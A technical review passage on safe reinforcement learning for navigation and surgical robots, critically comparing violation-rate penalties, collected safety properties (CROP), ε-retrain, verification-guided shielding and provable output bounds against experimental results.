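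Avoiding the regions that the properties cover can even make the robot less safe. If the properties cover obstacles in front and at the sides but not behind, the robot receives no penalty for backing into one. An additional fixed penalty for every collision would discourage this.

The way the sampling algorithm combines properties creates another loophole. Suppose a policy has a violation rate of 40% for obstacles in front and 0% for obstacles on the left. When the only nearby obstacle is in front, Z is 0.4. If there is also an obstacle close on the left, the algorithm pools the samples from both regions and Z falls to 0.2. The robot can therefore halve its penalty for approaching an obstacle ahead by staying close to a wall on its left. Using the larger of the two rates, or their sum, would remove this incentive.

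Finally, the violation rate can fall because a policy has improved only on inputs that never occur. If the one-sensor robot's surroundings produce only distances between 0.04 and 0.05, a policy that learns to turn between 0.03 and 0.04 lowers its violation rate from 40% to 20% without changing the robot's behaviour. The program could draw its samples from states the robot has visited, perhaps with small random changes, but it would then miss dangerous states that are rare in training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists differences between the states met in training and in deployment as one reason learned policies break safety constraints. Reporting separate rates for the whole region and for visited states would show whether an improvement affects the robot's behaviour.

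Two other methods in Marzari and colleagues' 2025 overview address the faulty decisions more directly. The first, ε-retrain, starts some training runs in areas where the robot previously broke a safety requirement, and does so less often as training continues. In these runs, the robot can't initially avoid those areas by choosing another route.

The second method adds a control layer to the finished policy. A program first searches for unsafe regions with the sampling methods used to enumerate safe inputs. While the robot runs, the layer checks each action and changes any that would take the robot out of the remaining safe set. In a simulated task with an aquatic drone, this reduced the collision rate of ordinary PPO from 11.22% to zero and raised its success rate from 84.2% to 87.0%. The policy's own violation rate stays the same, so the robot's safety depends on the control layer and on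 how completely the search found the unsafe regions.

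## Writing safety properties by hand or collecting them during training

A violation-rate penalty discourages only the mistakes that its safety properties describe. Designers can write these properties by hand, or the training program can generate them from the robot's collisions.

### What a hand-written rule requires

Whoever writes a rule has to know the robot's top speed, which determines the front limit of 0.05, and its width, because a laser measures distance from the sensor and not from the edge of the body. If obstacles move, the rule's writer also has to know their speed. When a person walks towards the robot at the robot's own speed, the gap closes twice as fast as it does with a wall, so a limit that works for walls is too short.

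The sensor layout limits what a rule can express. With 21 lasers spread evenly around the robot, neighbouring beams are about 17 degrees apart. Half a metre away, the gap between them is 15 centimetres wide, so a table leg can stand there without changing any reading. No interval on the laser values can distinguish that table leg from free space.

Marzari and colleagues add that when obstacles move, nobody can list every unsafe situation in advance. Earlier studies that used the violation rate in training had only three to five rules. Navigation rules like those for the TurtleBot3 don't forbid standing still, which is the wrong choice when an obstacle is approaching.

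Marchesini and colleagues counted how many hand-written properties covered each unsafe state that the robot reached in training. The average was below one, so some unsafe states were not covered by any property. Their share may be larger than the average suggests, because a state covered by two properties counts twice. If the average were 0.8 and 10% of the states were covered by two properties, 30% would be covered by none. The violation penalty is zero after a collision in an uncovered state, so the robot learns less from that collision than it would with an indicator cost.

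### Adding a property after an unsafe event

Marchesini and colleagues address this with the method they used for the simulated drone. After each unsafe event, the program adds a property that covers a fixed-size region around the unsafe state and forbids the action that led to it, so every unsafe state has at least one property. The average number of properties per unsafe state grew during training, which they attribute to rare situations in which several actions are wrong at once. A generated property forbids only one action, so they also kept the hand-written rules.

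A region of fixed size also covers fewer situations. The hand-written front-obstacle property applies wherever the target is, while a generated one applies only when the target is close to where it was at the time of the event. On one navigation task, policies trained with regions that covered every target position did better than policies trained with the same narrow interval for every input, which in turn did better than policies trained with an indicator penalty. Widening the intervals for the target is therefore worthwhile, but it again requires knowledge about the task, because the designer has to know that the target's position doesn't matter.

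### How CROP works

CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties, generates the whole list during training. In each episode (one run of the robot), it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty store of properties.
2. When the cost signal reports an unsafe event, take the state just before it and the action that led to it.
3. Create a property that forbids this action whenever each input lies in [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ], where xᵢ is the input's value in that state and ε is a small number.
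4. If the store already contains a similar property for the same action, merge the two. Otherwise, add the new one.
5. Estimate the violation rate on the stored properties and subtract it from the reward.

The intervals extend only downwards from the observed values. For a laser, this adds states in which the obstacle is even closer. For the target's heading, it adds directions on only one side, for no obvious reason.

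CROP treats two properties as different if, for at least one input, one property's interval lies in a danger zone, such as [0, 0.09], and the gap between the two properties' intervals exceeds a threshold β, which Marzari and colleagues set to 0.1. In their example, both properties forbid driving forward, but an outer laser reads almost zero in one and close to its full range in the other. The gap is 0.86, so CROP keeps both properties. If both intervals for an input lie outside the danger zone, the gap between them doesn't count, however large it is.

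The pseudocode can't work as printed. It compares a new property only with stored ones whose region contains the state before the event. An empty store has no such properties, so the first property would never enter it. Two regions that share a state also have no gap between them for any input, so the similarity test would always succeed. The actual program probably compares the new property with every stored one for the same action.

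To merge two properties, CROP takes the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits for each input. Suppose a robot has two lasers that point diagonally forward, and driving forward is unsafe if either reads 0.05 or less. With ε at 0.02, two collisions produce these properties, both of which forbid driving forward:

| | Left laser | Right laser |
|---|---|---|
| First collision, at (0.04, 0.12) | [0.02, 0.04] | [0.10, 0.12] |
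| Second collision, at (0.12, 0.04) | [0.10, 0.12] | [0.02, 0.04] |
| Merged property | [0.02, 0.12] | [0.02, 0.12] |

The gap is 0.06 for both lasers, so CROP merges the properties. Every state in the two original regions is unsafe. The merged region is 12.5 times as large as the two combined, and in 49% of it both readings are above 0.05, so driving forward is safe there. A policy that drives forward only in those states makes no mistakes, but its violation rate on the merged property is 49%. It could lower that rate to zero by turning unnecessarily in those states.

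*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test. For every input, the lower limits of the two intervals must be within β of each other, and so must the upper limits. This prevents merges between regions with very different distant readings. But in the example the limits differ by only 0.08, so a β of 0.1 would allow the merge.

Repeated merges can make a region grow further. Emptying the store before each episode limits this growth, although Marzari and colleagues added that step because the number of properties became too large.

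### CROP's experiments

Marzari and colleagues trained a simulated TurtleBot3 in two arenas, one with fixed blocks and one with moving cylinders. The policy received 21 laser distance readings from all around the robot, plus the distance and heading to the target. Its six actions were driving forward, turning left or right with or without forward motion, and standing still. A collision triggered the cost signal but didn't end the episode.

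The experiments covered four versions of PPO, each trained ten times. One used CROP, one used a violation penalty based on hand-written rules, one used an indicator penalty and one used the Lagrangian method. CROP's violation estimates used 10,000 random inputs. The Lagrangian method's cost limit was based on the average cost of the penalty methods and was 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones.

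With fixed obstacles, CROP had the highest success rate and significantly reduced collisions during training. With moving obstacles, its success and cost were similar to or better than the other methods'. The Lagrangian method stayed within its limits but reached the fewest targets. It also had more violations than CROP, so Marzari and colleagues reject the explanation that it was taking longer, safer routes.

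They also report that, with fixed obstacles, CROP's lower violation rate amounts to 180 fewer collisions than with hand-written rules and 11,740 fewer than with the indicator penalty. These figures count violations among random inputs, not collisions of the moving robot. They exactly equal the differences in violation rate, 0.09 and 5.87 percentage points, multiplied by the 200,000 random inputs (10,000 for each of twenty properties). The figures for moving obstacles, 11,200 and 4,000, come from differences of 5.60 and 2.00 points in the same way.

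The better comparison uses ProVe on the finished policies, because it tests them all on the same five hand-written rules. Lower values are better:

| Forbidden movement | CROP, moving obstacles | Hand-written, moving | CROP, fixed obstacles | Hand-written, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Left | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
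| Diagonally right | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Diagonally left | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.89 |

The indicator penalty's sums are 2.17 with moving obstacles and 2.58 with fixed ones, and the Lagrangian method's are 2.03 and 2.22. The paper labels these values as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions. In a similar table by Marchesini and colleagues, PPO without a safety penalty scores between 0.24 and 0.5. Read as percentages, those scores would make the policy implausibly safe. CROP's policies therefore still break the five rules on about a third of the regions, on average.

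CROP clearly does better than the indicator penalty. If the five rates vary independently between runs, the difference in the sums is about five standard errors in each arena. The difference between CROP and hand-written rules is only 1.4 standard errors with moving obstacles and 0.9 with fixed ones, so it could be due to chance. A tie would still be a good result for CROP, because only the other method used these rules in training.

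Marzari and colleagues then tested the policies in an arena that they had not seen in training:

| Method | Targets reached | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Indicator penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 | 79.7 |
| Lagrangian method | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The cost of 84.9 for hand-written rules is 35 times the cost for the indicator penalty, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some of these robots may have got stuck inside obstacles, since a collision did not end the episode. This is also the only result in which CROP beats hand-written rules by a wide margin, so it needs an explanation before it can count as evidence for collecting properties.

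The hand-written baseline apparently did not include the additional property that Marchesini and colleagues generate after an unsafe event, so collisions outside its five or so regions were not penalized. CROP always had at least one property to test. Some of CROP's advantage may therefore come from penalizing every collision, regardless of the shape of its regions. Adding a fixed penalty to the baseline for collisions outside its regions would test this.

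Marzari and colleagues support their case by showing that CROP used many more properties than the hand-written method, and that the number grew towards the end of training. But the number also depends on the threshold β. Lowering β prevents merges, so a longer list doesn't necessarily cover more dangerous situations.

### What collected properties give up

CROP has no properties until a collision occurs, and it starts every episode with an empty store, even though Marchesini and colleagues wanted to spare the robot repeated collisions. This matters little in a simulator. On a physical robot, every property would require a real collision, and if that collision ended the run, the store would never hold two properties to merge.

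A newly collected property also gives little more information than an indicator cost. With 21 lasers, two target values and intervals 0.05 wide, its region contains about 3 in 10³¹ of the possible inputs. The policy will usually make the same wrong decision throughout such a small region, so the violation rate will usually be 100%. For example, if the one-sensor robot drives forward at 0.045 and collides, a region from 0.035 to 0.045 gives a rate of 100%. A region from 0.015 to 0.045 would give 50%, because it includes shorter distances at which the policy turns.

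CROP can also forbid a correct action instead of the one that caused the collision. In the earlier example of a fast approach, the one-sensor robot's last action before the collision was a turn at 0.017, which came too late. With ε at 0.01, CROP would forbid turning between 0.007 and 0.017, although the mistake was driving forward earlier. The policy turns throughout this region, so its violation rate there is 100%, and the penalty discourages the correct action.

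A proof about such a property would be valid but misleading. A verifier could prove that a policy never turns between 0.007 and 0.017, but that would not show the robot is safe. Someone has at least decided that each hand-written rule makes sense. Engineers could review collected properties too, but each one for the 21-laser robot consists of 23 intervals, and CROP discards them after every episode. Marzari and colleagues avoided the problem by using the hand-written rules for their final verification.

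The harm from an oversized unsafe region depends on how the region is used. In the aquatic drone's control layer, marking some safe water as unsafe is acceptable because the robot only loses some room to move. In a penalty, the same error teaches the policy to avoid correct decisions. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) describes the control layer in more detail.

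The ε-retrain method is less sensitive to such errors because it uses collected regions only as starting points for training runs. A badly chosen region wastes some of these runs but doesn't forbid anything. Marzari and colleagues also used three collected regions for verification on a navigation task. PPO with ε-retrain had violation rates of 0.007%, 0.011% and 0.22% in these regions, compared with 0.012%, 0.017% and 0.59% for ordinary PPO. However, the regions came from ε-retrain's training runs, which gave an advantage to policies that had already trained in similar situations.

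### Legged robots

ε-retrain also provides evidence that collected regions can help with legged robots. Marzari and colleagues tested it on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated running robots with 12 and 18 inputs for the angles and velocities of their body parts. The robots had to stay below a speed limit. With Lagrangian PPO, Hopper violated its cost constraint during 57% of training steps, and ε-retrain reduced this to 4%. For HalfCheetah, the share fell from 33% to zero. By the end of training, all methods met the constraint, and the ordinary Lagrangian methods earned higher returns.

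The approach assumes that states close to an unsafe one are also unsafe. Marzari and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a power-grid task, so they stored exact states instead of intervals. On that task, ε-retrain with Lagrangian PPO raised the share of steps that violated the constraint from 44% to 59%. They verified only the navigation policies, so the locomotion results don't show that a violation rate is meaningful for a legged robot.

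A speed limit is an unusually simple rule. The policy for a four-legged robot in *Shield-Loco* (2026) receives joint angles and velocities, the body's linear and angular velocity, the positions of the four feet and the desired footholds, and returns target joint positions. Whether a knee angle leads to a fall depends on most of the other values, so a designer can't describe the unsafe cases with a few intervals. *Shield-Loco* instead uses a physics simulation to predict the effects of actions and filter out unsafe ones.

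A more basic problem with intervals here is that they let the positions of the feet relative to the body vary independently of the joint angles, which determine them. Almost every input in the box of intervals then describes an impossible pose. Without sensor noise, the possible inputs take up none of the box's volume, so a violation rate of 0% or 100% would be compatible with any behaviour on real inputs. A designer could avoid this by choosing intervals for the joint angles and calculating the foot positions from them.

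Another option is to write the rule about a quantity calculated from the state. Manganaris and colleagues describe this approach in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Each basic statement has the form μ(s) ≥ c. For a legged robot, μ(s) could be the height of the body and c the lowest safe height. The rule is easy to review, but verifying it requires a model of how the policy's actions change that height.

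### Camera images

With images, even a region around a recorded collision contains little more than slightly noisy copies of one picture. If the obstacle shifts sideways by one pixel, pixels along its edge can change from dark to bright, a change far larger than an interval of 0.05 allows. The region therefore does not include the same obstacle seen from a slightly different position. Marchesini and colleagues thought their method could in principle work with images but left this to future research.

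Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid writing rules about pixels. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a common approach of approximating the perception module so that safety can be analyzed on a low-dimensional state. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines regions over the input of a combined network and writes the rules in VNN-LIB. One rule requires the controller to turn right whenever the image indicates a right turn.

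To check what happens over several steps, the verifier also needs the image the camera would return in each new state. No simple equation gives that image, so *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a learned model that produces one image for each physical state. The tests covered a braking system in a driving simulator and three standard control tasks, including CartPole.

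A single image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) represents the camera as a function h(s, ξ) of the physical state s and the conditions ξ. A property must then hold for every ξ in a chosen set. The front-obstacle rule could keep almost its original form, requiring that the policy not drive forward at any distance from 0 to 0.05 under any permitted lighting condition.

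These methods make rules for camera-based policies easier to write and review, but a designer still has to choose the rules. The same models could also make it possible to collect properties from collisions, by defining a region around the robot's physical state instead of its camera image. In 2023, Marchesini and colleagues similarly proposed using a model of the environment to design the unsafe region.

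## What the training experiments found

Safety properties are useful in training only if the trained policies violate them less often. The Verona researchers first tested this on a simulated surgical robot, with an ordinary indicator cost as the penalty. Later experiments used the violation rate instead.

### A penalty for leaving the safe workspace

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm of the da Vinci surgical system. The arm has to grasp the fat that covers a kidney and lift it until a tumour underneath becomes visible. The policy receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the coordinates of the instrument's tip, the coordinates of its current target, and the distance between the two. At each step, the policy either moves the tip by 0.5 millimetres or keeps it still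 along each of three axes.

The reward rises from −1 to 0 during the task. The training program subtracts 1 whenever the tip leaves a safe workspace or the arm touches an organ, so a single penalty is as large as the whole range of the reward.

Eleven safety properties describe the limits of the workspace, with separate limits for approaching the tumour and for lifting the fat. After training, Pore and colleagues used interval propagation to compute the violation rate for each property. The average rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% with plain PPO. The penalty had almost no effect on task performance. The average score for how much of the tumour became visible was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it.

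The average violation rate is low because nine of the eleven properties have a rate of zero. The other two are a limit on sideways movement during the approach, which protects the spinal column and has a violation rate of 24.4%, and a limit on a different axis, with a rate of 9.4%. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to properties whose violation would do more damage.

The penalty also took a long time to work. Halfway through training, after 400 epochs, the policy with the penalty had an average violation rate of 39.31%, which is higher than the rate for the finished policy without a penalty.

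They also trained three policies with penalties for only some of the limits:

| Limits used in training | Average rate on those limits | Average rate on the other limits | Plain PPO on those other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Next three | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Last five | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

On the limits left out of training, these policies are about as unsafe as plain PPO, and on some they are much worse. The policy trained on the first three limits breaks one of the others on 100% of its input region, compared with 29.8% for plain PPO. Pore and colleagues suggest that a robot may compensate for staying inside some limits by crossing others. They write that each policy had no violations on the limits it was trained on, but their table lists rates of 14.3% and 1.6% for two of them.

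This is strong evidence that a list of properties has to be complete, because the robot doesn't learn the missing ones by itself. The size of the effect is less certain because, although the learning curves cover four training seeds, the violation rates include no measure of variation between seeds.

### Violation penalty against indicator penalty

The surgical experiment used only an indicator penalty, so it couldn't show whether a violation-rate penalty works better. Marchesini and colleagues compared the two penalties on the TurtleBot3. They built four simulated arenas, each four metres square, with either fixed blocks or moving cylinders. In two of the arenas, a collision ended the run. In the other two, the robot's lasers detected the obstacles, but the robot could drive through them and was penalized when it did.

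The researchers tested PPO and a value-based algorithm, each with either an indicator penalty or a violation penalty, as well as Lagrangian PPO. They trained each method ten times. In the arenas where a collision ended the run, the violation penalty led to at least as many successes as the other methods. The PPO versions also did better than the value-based ones, so the remaining navigation experiments used only PPO.

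In the arenas with passable obstacles, plain PPO reached the most targets but had the highest cost. The Lagrangian method usually kept its cost within the limit but reached the fewest targets and never learned to navigate well among moving obstacles. The violation penalty matched or beat the indicator penalty on both successes and cost.

By the end of training, the estimated violation rate was also about 2.2 percentage points lower than with the indicator penalty in one arena and 4.6 points lower in the other. Marchesini and colleagues convert these differences into 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions, which are the differences multiplied by 60,000. Like the similar counts for CROP, these probably refer to random inputs, not movements the robot made.

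The clearest result comes from a larger arena that the robots had not seen in training, with fixed and moving obstacles. The table gives averages and standard deviations, and the last column divides the average cost by the average number of targets.

| Method | Targets reached | Cost | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Indicator penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
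| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian method | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty reached three times as many targets as the Lagrangian method at about the same cost. It reached 20% more targets than the indicator penalty at 30% less cost. For averages over ten policies, the differences from the indicator penalty are about 2.3 standard errors for targets and 2.9 for cost, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges for these two methods overlap, but they describe how much individual policies vary.

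However, the test used only the best model from each training run, and the paper doesn't define "best". If Marchesini and colleagues chose the models by their results in the test arena, the figures are too optimistic. Such a choice would also favour methods whose models vary a lot during training. A designer who trains one policy and keeps the final version may get worse results than those in the table.

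The two penalties may also differ in size. If the violation penalty is smaller for a collision, the robot trained with it has less reason to avoid obstacles, which could explain why it reached more targets. But a smaller penalty would normally also lead to more collisions, and this robot had a lower cost, so penalty size is probably not the whole explanation. Testing indicator penalties of several sizes would show how much size matters.

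The advantage also depends on the set-up. In the later CROP experiments, policies trained using a violation penalty with hand-written rules had a far higher cost in an unseen arena than policies trained using an indicator penalty.

### The verified rates after training

Marchesini and colleagues then ran ProVe on the policies trained with passable obstacles. The values in this table are fractions of each property's input region:

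| Forbidden movement | Plain PPO | Indicator penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, fixed obstacles | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Left, fixed | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Right, fixed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| **Sum, fixed** | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Forward, moving obstacles | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Left, moving | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
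| Right, moving | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| **Sum, moving** | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The violation penalty has the lowest sum of the three rates in both arenas. The paper lists the Lagrangian method's sum with fixed obstacles as 1.21, but the method's three rates add up to 1.17.

These differences could all be due to chance, so they are weaker evidence than the driving test. If each average covers ten policies and the three rates vary independently, the violation penalty's advantage over the indicator penalty is 0.7 standard errors with fixed obstacles and 1.4 with moving ones. Its advantage over the Lagrangian method is less than one standard error in both arenas.

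The improvement over plain PPO is much clearer for moving obstacles, where the violation penalty lowered the sum from 1.00 to 0.31. But the indicator penalty lowered it to 0.44, about four fifths of the same reduction, so most of the improvement seems to come from having a penalty at all. Plain PPO's sum is uncertain, because the paper reports a spread of 0.0 for all three of its rates. Ten separately trained policies are unlikely to agree so closely, so Marchesini and colleagues may have verified fewer than ten.

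The Lagrangian method has the lowest rate for driving forward in both arenas. This may reflect passivity, since the policies trained with it also reached the fewest targets.

No method reached an average violation rate of zero on any of the three properties. Policies trained with the violation penalty still violate each property on about 10% of its region when obstacles move and 37% when they are fixed. The robot has at least five actions, so if each property forbids only one of them, a policy that chose at random would violate it on at most 20% of the region, which is less than the 37% with fixed obstacles.

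The trained policies still likely drive better than a random one. Most readings in a region rarely occur in an arena with fixed blocks, and training does not correct the policy's decisions on those readings. The moving cylinders may produce more varied readings, which would explain the lower rates in that arena. But neither set of rates supports the claim that the robot follows its rules for every input.

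### Narrow regions and a drone

Even when the regions used the same narrow interval for every input, a penalty based on the violation rate did better than an indicator penalty. Marchesini and colleagues think this is because the violation rate includes information about neighbouring states.

But narrow regions contain little of this information. A more likely explanation may be how each penalty treats exploration. PPO samples its actions during training, so some collisions result from low-probability actions. An indicator penalty punishes these collisions like any others. The violation estimate counts only inputs on which the forbidden action has the highest score, so it can be zero after such a collision. The estimate therefore penalizes the robot mainly for collisions that its finished policy would also cause. Training with an indicator penalty that applies only when the robot takes its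 highest-scoring action would distinguish between the two explanations.

The drone experiment used Safe-DroneRun, a standard simulated task, with ten training runs per method and the same training settings as for navigation. The Lagrangian method did not reliably keep the cost below its limit of 20. The violation penalty gave the best balance between reward and cost, which suggests that it does not depend on the TurtleBot3 or on settings tuned for it. But all the properties covered small regions around unsafe states, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties based on large regions.

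### The current form of the method

Marzari and colleagues present the current version of the violation penalty in a 2025 journal article. It uses the sampling with probabilistic guarantees described earlier, and they tested the method on standard benchmarks and on physical navigation robots. They report that policies trained with the penalty encountered significantly fewer unsafe states and performed better than policies trained with existing methods.

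The method has also moved closer to CROP. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, has a section with the same title as the article. The notation in the thesis includes a buffer of safety properties, the size of the area around an unsafe state and a similarity threshold for merging two properties. All three are components of CROP, so the current method apparently collects its properties during training. Comparing finished policies therefore again requires a fixed set of rules.

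The thesis also covers navigation for colonoscopy and the use of verification to choose among finished policies. Selection can work without changing the reward, but it requires a lot of training if safe policies are rare. Only 28 of Amir and colleagues' 780 policies passed every check, and at that rate a designer would have to train about 28 policies to expect one that passes.

### Restarting where the policy failed

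The ε-retrain method of Marzari and colleagues changes where the robot starts each training run. It collects regions around unsafe states, much as CROP does. The robot starts in one of these regions with probability ε and anywhere in the environment otherwise. During training, ε decreases linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum.

The method uses the violation rate only to check the finished policies. During training, an indicator cost is enough to determine where the program places the robot. Placing the robot requires a simulator that can reset it to a particular state.

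Marzari and colleagues combined ε-retrain with PPO and with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm that also limits how much each update can change the policy. TRPO's theory gives a lower limit on how much an update improves the return. To plan an update, the algorithm estimates the new policy's return from runs of the old policy. The error of this estimate is at most

4α²γk / (1 − γ)²

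Here α is the largest probability that the two policies choose different actions in the same state, γ is the discount factor, and k is the largest amount by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average choice. With ε-retrain, k becomes

(1 − ε)k + εk′

where k′ is the corresponding amount in runs that start in the stored regions. Since ordinary runs can start anywhere, including in those regions, k′ can't be larger than k. The limit on the error therefore stays the same or becomes smaller.

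This result has little practical value. With γ at 0.99 and policies that differ on at most 1% of decisions, the original limit is about 4k. If k′ is half of k and ε is 0.5, the limit falls to about 3k, which is still three times the largest possible effect of a single action. The theorem also concerns reward rather than safety, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. They add that most practical training algorithms don't follow the theory exactly.

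The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. They are also unusually large, with 50 training runs for each combination of eight algorithms and four tasks, or 1,600 runs in total. The tasks involve the two running robots described earlier, a power grid, and a wheeled robot that takes 22 inputs and sets its forward and turning speeds.

Unconstrained PPO and TRPO earned more reward on the running tasks because the reward grows with speed and these policies broke the speed limit more often. On the navigation task, ε-retrain raised the return of both algorithms. It also lowered PPO's cost but left TRPO's unchanged.

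The results for Lagrangian TRPO were similar to those above for Lagrangian PPO. ε-retrain reduced the share of training steps that broke the cost constraint from 51% to 25% for Hopper and from 17% to zero for HalfCheetah. On navigation, the share fell from 64% to 56% with TRPO and from 46% to 44% with PPO. On the power grid, it rose from 58% to 79%. A robot restarted in front of an obstacle can try again to turn away, but a power grid restarted in an unstable state may produce more violations before the policy can correct it.

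To verify the navigation policies, Marzari and colleagues chose three of the stored regions and computed how often the policy's speeds in them would cause a collision. PPO had lower rates with ε-retrain in all three. The other results, each without and then with ε-retrain, are more mixed:

| Algorithm | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
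| Lagrangian PPO | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

ε-retrain did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, counting those with PPO. With Lagrangian PPO, the average in the second region is zero, so every trained policy obeyed the rule throughout that region, unless small violations were rounded down to zero.

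These rates are far below the 10% and 37% that Marchesini and colleagues measured with the violation penalty, but this doesn't show that ε-retrain is safer than the penalty. The regions here surround single collisions, the rule is about speeds rather than which movement to choose, and even ordinary PPO has rates below 1%. Comparing the two methods would require verifying both sets of policies on the same regions.

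Marzari and colleagues also ran TRPO policies on a physical TurtleBot3 in difficult situations, with either all or only some of its laser readings available. As they had expected, a robot that had rarely met unsafe situations in training drove straight at its target and collided, while one trained with ε-retrain chose a longer and safer route. The evidence is pictures and a video of selected situations, so it shows that the difference can occur on a real robot but not how often.

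### A shield only where the proof fails

A shield can prevent violations that remain after training by replacing dangerous actions while the robot runs, but checking every action can take a lot of computing time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time with verification-guided shielding, which divides the policy's inputs into safe and possibly unsafe regions, then turns the shield on only in the possibly unsafe ones.

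In the earlier example, a verifier proved the one-sensor robot safe for distances from 0 to 0.02 before running out of time, so the shield only needs to check the policy's actions between 0.02 and 0.05. If the policy's action in that interval is to drive forward, the shield makes the robot turn instead. The combined system never breaks the rule, although the network alone still has a violation rate of 40%.

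The saving depends on how often the robot enters the undecided region. If a shield takes 20 milliseconds per check and is active on one step in ten, it adds an average of 2 milliseconds per step instead of 20. If the robot's readings in the region always lie between 0.04 and 0.05, the method would save nothing there, because the shield would be active at every step.

The experiments also show why a good test record doesn't justify leaving out the shield. The five best policies had no collisions in 100 trials, yet Corsi and colleagues proved that each had unsafe inputs. A run of 100 trials without a collision only shows that the collision rate is probably below about 3%.

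The strength of the guarantee depends on how the program finds the safe regions. With a sound verifier, the shield is off only where the policy provably obeys the rule. For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification, so their guarantee there is only probabilistic. Missing a small unsafe area during sampling is a more serious problem for a shield than for a penalty, because the shield would be off where the robot needs it, while the penalty estimate would only be slightly too low.

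Shielding and penalties can work together, because training with a violation penalty could reduce the computation the shield needs even if it never brings the violation rate to zero. The shield has to be on wherever the policy breaks the rule, so the violation rate is a lower limit on the share of the region the shield must cover. The shield could be off in up to 95% of the region for a policy with a violation rate of 5%, compared with at most 60% for a policy with a rate of 40%.

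### How far the results carry

Every experiment in this section comes from a paper co-written by Corsi, Marchesini or Marzari. Researchers in Irvine, Jerusalem, Madrid, Pittsburgh and Boston were involved in some of the later work, but they collaborated on new methods and did not independently replicate the training results. The University of Verona's record of the 2025 journal article by Marzari and colleagues lists one Scopus citation, a sign of how new the current version is.

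A replication would be most useful for the comparison between the violation and indicator penalties. The violation penalty did better in the driving test, but the verified rates are inconclusive. If policies vary as much as they did in 2023, the observed differences in the sums would reach two standard errors with about 75 training runs per method for fixed obstacles and about 20 for moving ones. The ε-retrain study used 50 runs per method, so experiments of roughly this size are feasible. A replication should also use the final policy from every run and test several weights for each penalty.

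The range of robots is narrow too. The surgical arm and the drone were simulated, and the physical tests described above used a TurtleBot3. Its tasks suit the method because a few laser readings largely determine whether a movement is dangerous, and the policy either chooses from a short list of movements or sets two speeds. Where the papers report the number of inputs, the policies have between 8 and 22. None of the results shows that a penalty based on boxes of inputs would help a robot that has to control many joints or interpret camera images.

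A designer could still train with the estimated penalty if the network were too large to verify, but would have to evaluate the finished policy with new random samples and driving tests instead of a proof.

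## Penalties built from provable bounds on the network's output

A training penalty can be based on a provable upper bound on how far the forbidden action's score can exceed the best permitted score anywhere in the input region. If this bound is below zero, the policy never chooses the forbidden action in that region. The bound also gives training a usable gradient. A sampled violation rate does not, and a sample without violations does not prove that the region contains none.

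### The loss

For an input x, the lead of the forbidden action k over the best permitted action is

m(x) = y_k(x) − max y_i(x), taken over all i ≠ k

Any sound method, such as interval propagation, can provide a number U that m(x) never exceeds in the region. The training program then minimizes

L_RL + λ · max(0, U)

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ is the weight of the penalty. A negative U makes the penalty zero and proves the property for the current network. At exactly zero, the two actions could still tie for some input, which the designer can rule out by adding a small margin to U.

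Suppose the one-sensor robot scores wd − b for driving forward, with w = 100 and b = 3, and 0 for turning. The lead is largest at d = 0.05, so

U = 0.05w − b = 2

The derivative of U is 0.05 with respect to w and −1 with respect to b. If λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the penalty lowers w by 0.005 and raises b by 0.1 at each update. After 20 updates, w is 99.9, b is 5 and U is −0.005, so the robot provably turns at every distance from 0 to 0.05. If w were fixed at 100, the penalty would be zero at b = 5.

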